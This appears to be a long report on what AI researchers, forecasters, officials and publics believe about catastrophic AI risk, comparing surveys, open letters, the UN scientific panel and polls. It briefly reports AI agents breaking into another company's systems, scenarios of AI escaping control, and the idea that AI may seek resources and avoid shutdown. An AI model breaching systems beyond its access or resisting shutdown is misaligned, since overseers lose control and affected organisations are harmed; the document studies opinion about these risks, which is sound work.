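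The lack of an AI Hiroshima deserves less weight than it usually gets as an explanation for the missing consensus, though it is the most popular one. Hiroshima itself didn't produce an agreement on controlling the bomb, and several other dangers led to treaties or rules before any comparable disaster. A visible disaster might affect public fear more than governments' willingness to sign agreements.

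Speed and private ownership are plausible obstacles, but nobody has tested them well. The Baruch Plan failed even though the technology was slower and owned by governments, although both conditions would probably make an agreement on AI easier to enforce. Declining trust in institutions is the explanation with the weakest support. It may explain why American or European voters doubt official warnings, but it can't explain why the Chinese government won't let outsiders examine its companies' AI models. Stalin was just as unwilling to admit inspectors in 1946.

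## What experts believe: surveys, open letters and official assessments

In the worked example, holding back made sense only for a government that thought a catastrophe fairly likely. Specialists' estimates of that probability range from practically zero to near certainty and depend heavily on the question asked.

### What AI researchers answer

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of these 2,778 researchers. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. A second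 group considered only the next hundred years, and their median was also 5%. A third group estimated the probability that humans' inability to control AI would cause such a disaster, and their median was 10%.

The third result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, but the gap suggests that many gave a rough impression rather than a calculated estimate.

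Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Other critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the second complaint well. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who began the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the figure can't have come only from people who were already very worried. But their answers make Dietterich's complaint more serious, because someone who has never thought about extinction and has to enter a number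 may write 5% to mean "I can't rule it out".

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take the survey and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. The response rate they report, 7.6%, counts everyone who started the survey. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse through error or poor judgement (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

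O'Donovan and colleagues see this finding as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't show that they consider it improbable. A researcher could think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. In the same survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew (2025). Similarly, 68% of respondents in the AI Impacts survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of that 68% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

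People on both sides claim more support than these surveys show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to a "broad consensus in the field" that AI with the wrong goals poses a significant threat of catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a normal technology. Most researchers seem to fall between these positions, considering disaster unlikely but the risk large enough to take seriously.

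### The newest surveys

Both surveys are old by the standards of AI. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, whether the harm came from misuse, wrong goals or an accident. The experts put five risks above 10% even if people took practical precautions.

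These numbers are alarming partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. It covers more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina passed. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack and one who expects a plague could therefore give the same answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, company leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert saw an 80%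 chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look cautious. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

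People who work on American national security expect AGI much sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected something like it within a few years. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the most they would accept to keep America's lead. They answered before the break-ins of summer 2026 became public. The sample is small, but governments listen to these people more than to most academics.

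Researchers may also have become keener on slowing AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% preferred the current speed and 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two questions differ, so the figures can't show exactly how much opinion has changed.

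| Source | When asked | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (15%) | Chance of extinction or similar | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers (about 4%) | Greatest single worry | 3% named existential risk |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Chance of a catastrophe within five years, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 risks |
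| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | A standing panel of experts and superforecasters | When AGI will arrive, if it does this century | Medians of 2050 and 2047 |
| Sandle | Reported in November 2026 | AI researchers | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI | More than half in favour |

### What a median hides

A group can have a median answer of 5% whether it has a consensus or is deeply divided. The median is 5% if everyone answers 5%, and also if one person answers 5% and the others split evenly between zero and 50%.

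AI researchers look more like the second group. On the general extinction question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. About 47% gave at least 10%, so the median would have doubled if another three or four people in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%. A difference of about that size is probably most of the reason the median was 10% on the question about losing control, where 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

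A minister could take the probability of catastrophe from the same survey as 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean), and the choice could change policy. In the worked example, a government that used 5% would race whatever it expected its rival to do, while one that used 16% would hold back if it was about 76% sure that its rival would too.

AI systems' estimates of extinction risk vary far less than the researchers' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same extinction question. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates aren't independent evidence about the danger, because the models were trained on much of the same human writing.

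Experts may also misjudge what their colleagues think. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet a majority gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance. Some of the 55% may have been thinking of the public's fears, but a worried researcher could easily believe that most of the field finds such worries foolish. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed specialists in language technology and asked them to predict one another's answers. The specialists greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed simply building bigger systems would solve practical problems.

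### What the disagreement is about

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the wide range of estimates partly to different definitions of disaster and partly to different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard it is to give AI the right goals, and how institutions will respond. Differences in these assumptions compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose one expert thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will become powerful enough to be a threat this century, a 50% chance that such a system would have dangerous goals, and a 50% chance that people would fail to stop it. The chance of catastrophe is then 20%. A second expert who puts the same three chances at 20%, 10% and 10% gets 0.2%, which is 100 times lower, even though the two experts differ by at most a factor of five on any single question.

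**How fast capability grows.** In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. Other researchers in the same survey were asked an almost identical-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every occupation, and put the 50% point at 2116. The main dispute now is whether AI will speed up AI research and so improve itself faster and faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts expect this to cause an explosion of capabilities.

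Forecasts of AI progress are easy to misread. Experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that 23% of the panel would later judge progress by 2030 to have been "rapid." The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after readers noticed the mistake.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve that goal. The experts who worried least tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. They may have been too busy to read the arguments, or may have heard enough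 to decide that they weren't worth reading. Either way, some of the disagreement is between people who have studied the question and people who haven't.

Risk estimates also depend on **whether institutions will adapt**, and computer scientists have no special expertise in predicting that. An expert who expects companies and governments to notice and fix problems will give a low estimate of the risk even if they accept that AI will be powerful and hard to control. This may be why the Delphi experts gave lower figures when they assumed that people would take precautions.

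### When opposed experts talk to each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters argued in teams for several months and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. Grace and colleagues report that by the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The remaining gap suggests that unfamiliarity with each other's arguments was not the main reason they disagreed.

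The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024). After weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had moved much. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

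The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Severe harm included outcomes such as a collapse in population or widespread misery. The sceptics therefore took AI's risks seriously, but they mostly thought that radical change would take much longer and that a prediction of extinction needed extraordinary evidence.

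Nobody can tell yet which group was right. The superforecasters had better records on politics and economics, but both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the specialists 8.6%. The institute checked the early results and found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how much they worried about extinction.

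Events seem to change people's minds more than arguments do. In the summer of 2025, the institute's current panel rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Nine months later, among those who answered both times, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between the two groups. However, 74% of participants changed their rating by less than one point, and the scale measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous.

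### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have set out the most developed sceptical position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They don't deny that AI systems are improving quickly, but they argue that a new ability in the laboratory has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Hospitals, banks and power companies do this slowly because they are responsible for mistakes, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society has time to respond.

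Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a very clever system can do only what its surroundings allow, so people can control it with methods they already use for unreliable software and staff, such as limiting its permissions, monitoring what it does, keeping records and building in ways to stop it. They think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction well enough to base policy on it, and they prefer measures that would help across many futures, such as better defences against cyberattacks. In their view, trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies would make matters worse, because a failure at any of them would then affect everyone.

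In November 2025 they published a joint article with some of their most prominent opponents, including Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. The two sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a system that could do everything the best humans can. They agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon, but still disagreed about whether that was likely. They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI reliable goals, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for any company that secretly uses AI to improve itself very quickly.

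The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. Ordinary network security would probably have stopped OpenAI's agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But their argument also relies on organisations taking ordinary precautions, and one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to. The agents could also break in without hospitals or banks adopting them first. Slow adoption protects people from AI's mistakes at work, but much less from an agent that breaks into their computers.

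### From one sentence to a resignation

Open letters, unlike private survey responses, show what researchers will publicly endorse. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no leading company paused. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of academics.

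Many prominent people signed the sentence partly because it didn't commit them to any particular policy. A signatory could favour a ban, a new regulator or only more research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Many more people signed this statement, but the three company heads did not.

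The next major statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came from workers at the AI companies on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they didn't ask for a slowdown yet. Their request was still more specific than the one-sentence statement of 2023, because someone would have to design, pay for and test those tools.

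Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, which drew about 24 million views in two days. He wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said that many executives and senior researchers toned down their fears when they spoke to the press.

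Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

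Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, records two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Williams's has a time limit and a condition, and is partly an argument for regulation.

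### What the warnings are worth

Signatures on an open letter show that a worry is respectable, which can matter a great deal in a field where people may wrongly think they are alone. A public list also creates some common knowledge. But it can't show what share of experts agree, because nobody counts the people who read the letter and didn't sign. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard typically put the chance of extinction or something similar at around 50% before it began, ten times the median among AI researchers.

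AI companies' employees know things that outsiders don't, including what their unreleased systems can do. But people who believe that AI will soon be immensely powerful are also more likely to take jobs at these companies, so employees' agreement on this may partly reflect who applied.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues, more cynically, that warnings about extinction work as free advertising because they publicize how powerful the companies' products are. A company that warns of disaster while selling the product does invite this suspicion. It may also hope for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

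Psychologists have long known that people find a speaker more convincing when the message goes against the speaker's own interests. In an experiment published in 1966, Elaine Walster and colleagues found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts and unpersuasive when he argued for weaker ones. Warnings from AI companies should be very persuasive if they plainly go against the companies' interests, but listeners can't tell whether they do. Whether someone takes a warning from Sam Altman as an admission or as marketing will depend on whether they think alarm is bad or good for business.

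Acting against one's own interests is better evidence of sincerity than words are. A chief executive who warns of extinction and keeps building AI gives up nothing. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that could limit their own employers. It is hard to explain either act as advertising. But a resignation only shows how strongly one person believes something, and sincere people can be wrong.

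Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who respond to calls to stop by saying that no company can safely slow down alone. They want governments, rivals or outside bodies to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". The companies are in the same kind of stag hunt as governments. Their position is coherent, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to continue.

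### How official assessments reach their wording

Governments have tried to address these problems by commissioning joint assessments. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A team of researchers writes the text, and a panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They summarise evidence and do not recommend policies. Where experts disagree, as they do about loss of control, the writers describe the disagreement without trying to settle it.

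The AI report's summary doesn't need government approval, unlike the IPCC's. This makes the report faster to produce and probably franker, but it also means that a government can praise it without having accepted any of its findings.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 places, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Guterres proposed the members, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which has most of the world's computing power and two citizens on the panel.

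The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Its members had less than five months to write it. The report covers seven subjects, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety. The panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It plans further briefs on urgent subjects, like the one on the Hugging Face breach, and a second annual report in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

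Specialists who disagree about the size of the danger can all accept this warning because it contains no probability. Bengio's own statement at the launch didn't give one either. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% could both agree with that, but it leaves governments to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so its publication of the full warning is still notable, although its English service is mainly for foreigners.

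Salvaggio's main objection to the report is its definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio fears that policymakers who start from this definition will blame the machine rather than the company responsible for it. He concedes that the report elsewhere identifies decisions about design and deployment as the main causes of harm.

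He is right that official language can hide who is responsible. But the older definition, in which an AI system pursues objectives that humans gave it, excludes a system that has picked up a different goal in training, which is one of the panel's chief concerns. A better definition would mention both the developers and the possibility that their system doesn't do what they intended.

Ahmed's complaint about the panel's ties to AI companies' donors is harder to answer. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest and requires members to disclose them, but it doesn't bar people who have them. Such ties are common in AI safety because the field developed with money from a few rich donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, has also funded AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. That doesn't discredit their surveys, whose methods and results anyone can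 check. A panel's judgement is harder to check, so it would help if the UN published each member's interests with the report. Excluding everyone with a connection to the companies or their donors would make the panel look more independent, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier AI best.

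## What publics believe: polls and message tests

Voters can make it easier or harder for a government to accept limits on AI. The longest series of polls on their views come from the United States. Even there, as Our World in Data points out, comparable figures over many years are rare because most surveys measure opinion only once.

### What Americans fear

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023), and that November 43% were (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used almost the same wording. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 citizens that ended on 2 April, found 45%. Concern was therefore about the same as three years earlier, although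 AI systems had improved enormously.

Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives the figure was 44%, down from 45%. At least some of the rise among liberals probably came over the summer, because Democrats (52%) and Republicans (48%) were still close in the April survey. The comparison is rough, since many Democrats don't call themselves liberals.

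Two other September polls found even more worry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults for *Politico* that began five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Of those surveyed, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

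The AI break-ins and the warnings from company insiders came before these polls and may well have raised the numbers. But in September, 53% told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. And after weeks of news about runaway AI agents, 52% were still more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about the agents themselves. If Americans share a fear of AI, it is closer to a fear of misuse than of loss of control.

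The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that opinion was stable between February and July. Annenberg, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times, which makes the data unusually good for measuring change, because a shift can't come from reaching different people. Neither survey included a question about extinction. Asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, 42% expected it to be negative in the first survey and 39% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The second survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it can serve as a baseline for later polls but can't show how the news affected opinion.

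One answer that did change a great deal was opposition to new data centres in people's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% in four months, with increases among both Democrats and Republicans. People can see data centres from the road, so local construction may make AI a concern for people who have no opinion about superintelligence, much as fallout worried people who had never thought hard about nuclear strategy.

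### Why the numbers differ so much

Polls published between late May and the end of September 2026 found that anywhere from 27% to 73% of Americans fear extinction from AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the lowest figure, from a survey for the magazine The Argument.

| Poll | When | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
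| YouGov | March and April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% concerned |
| Jain | May and June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% say likely |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How big the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% say at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

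Some of the spread may be a real change over the summer, but much of it comes from how the questions were worded. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could sensibly tell one pollster that they are concerned about it and another that it is unlikely. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "will cause".

How polls treat undecided people also affects their results. In YouGov's April survey, 18% said they weren't sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. If YouGov had left out those who weren't sure, its 45% would have been 55%.

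People also give different answers when they have to compare AI with other dangers. In a 2023 survey, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction one at a time, and 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion. Respondents who could pick up to three most likely causes in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mostly chose older fears such as nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults in April 2023 to name the single most likely cause, only about 4% chose AI.

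In 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% concerned about AI, even though "a technology" includes both AI and nuclear weapons. The gap is within the margin of error, but the broader question should have produced a clearly higher figure. AI researchers made a similar mistake when they rated extinction through loss of control as more probable than extinction from AI in general. In both cases, many people were probably reporting how the wording made them feel. The polls are therefore a poor guide to how many Americans expect extinction, though they are better at tracking change over time if the pollster keeps the question the same.

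### Belief without priority

In the poll that Jain reports, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two. Most of the 6% who did prioritise AI were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

Jain's title overstates the result by saying that these voters "don't care", since someone who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, cares about it. But the result is very odd if people mean what they say about extinction. In the autumn of 1945, Americans similarly dreaded atomic war, but hardly any named the bomb as the country's main problem.

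One likely reason is that people expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In YouGov's April survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found the same pattern for generative AI, which produces text and images. 40% of Americans considered it very or extremely risky for society, 32% for the average American and 23% for themselves.

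Voters may also think they can do nothing about the danger, or see no candidate who offers to deal with it. Jain expects them to react only once the harm is real, and compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but they gave little indication of how badly the issue would hurt Republicans after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. The comparison is plausible, but abortion had well-organised movements on both sides for decades before the ruling, and AI has no movements on that scale.

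The low priority voters give AI matters because politicians respond to the issues that decide votes. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most polls don't test whether people still support a remedy when told of a drawback. But a senator who votes against such standards may still lose very few votes.

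Support also shrinks when people hear more about the benefits they would give up. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development because today's AI is "good enough", while 31% wanted to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. A pause is more drastic than safety standards, so it would be less popular even if the question didn't mention lost benefits, but opponents of either policy would constantly bring them up.

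### Rich countries worry more

Yvette Cooper's impression that people across the world feel the same about AI is partly right. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the American polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries in the first half of that year. In the median country, 42% of adults were equally concerned and excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited. No country had a majority who were mainly excited.

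Countries differ a great deal around these medians. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). Pew conducted a larger survey between February and June 2026, covering more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. Concern is especially widespread in high-income countries and is growing in some places (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). People in high-income countries are also more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). Americans were the third most pessimistic, with 71% expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

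Polling gives no reason to expect that publicity alone will make people in poorer countries such as India as worried about AI as Americans are. In 2025, about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. But *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that within many countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely to be excited. In South Korea, 39% of them were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Age may explain some of this difference, because young people both hear more about AI and like it more.

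The wording of questions also affects these results. Five days after Pew's report, Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern, also across 37 countries. Brazil shows how both findings can be right. It was one of the most worried countries in Pew's 2025 survey, but GZERO Media (2026) puts it among the four most positive in a global survey about whether AI would make society better or worse. People can be anxious about AI in their daily lives and still expect it to do good. Among Annenberg's American respondents, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 58% expected it to be bad for jobs.

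Western opinion about AI seems to be growing more pessimistic while Asian opinion stays fairly optimistic. According to The Next Web (2026), a survey of 15 countries found that the balance of positive over negative feeling in the United States had fallen from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. Among British adults under 25, it fell from 62 points in 2023 to 46 in 2026. People in Asian and emerging markets remained far more optimistic.

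They also disagree about whom to trust. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives these medians across the 25 countries:

| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Don't trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

A year later, by contrast, *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, reported that people in 12 countries and regions trusted China more than the US or the EU to regulate AI. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem among them. Pew had not surveyed any of these places in its 2025 study, so the result may be due more to the longer list of countries than to a change in opinion.

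An agreement that looked like an American or a Chinese project would face a lot of distrust from the start. The European Union is more widely trusted than the United States or China, but it has few of the leading AI companies. Most people prefer their own government, though the share is 89% in India and only 22% in Greece.

### China and India

A worldwide public consensus on catastrophic risk would have to include China and India, the two most populous countries, and the large international polls are weakest there. Pew's 2025 study left out China. In India, it found little general worry and very high trust in the government, but its questions were about daily life and regulation. A person who is relaxed about AI at work may still fear an engineered plague, so these results don't show what Indians think about extinction or loss of control.

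The best-known Chinese figures have the same limitation. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, publicized by Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents said products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

In April 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing institute, surveyed more than 500 people in China about the previous month's open letter calling for a six-month pause. About 27% supported the pause, but more than 90% wanted safety and governance rules for large AI models. The sample was too small and informal to represent China, and the survey is now very old. But if its results were roughly right, Chinese and American opinion may be closer on safety rules than on how much to fear AI.

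Neither government could cite these figures as proof that the other side's public wants restraint. Pollsters could look for such evidence, although Chinese respondents might be careful about contradicting official policy.

### What changes people's minds

In July and August 2026 the American research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, in which participants turned a dial while they listened to show how they felt about each sentence.

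The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, in mid-August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that a real example made catastrophe plausible to people.

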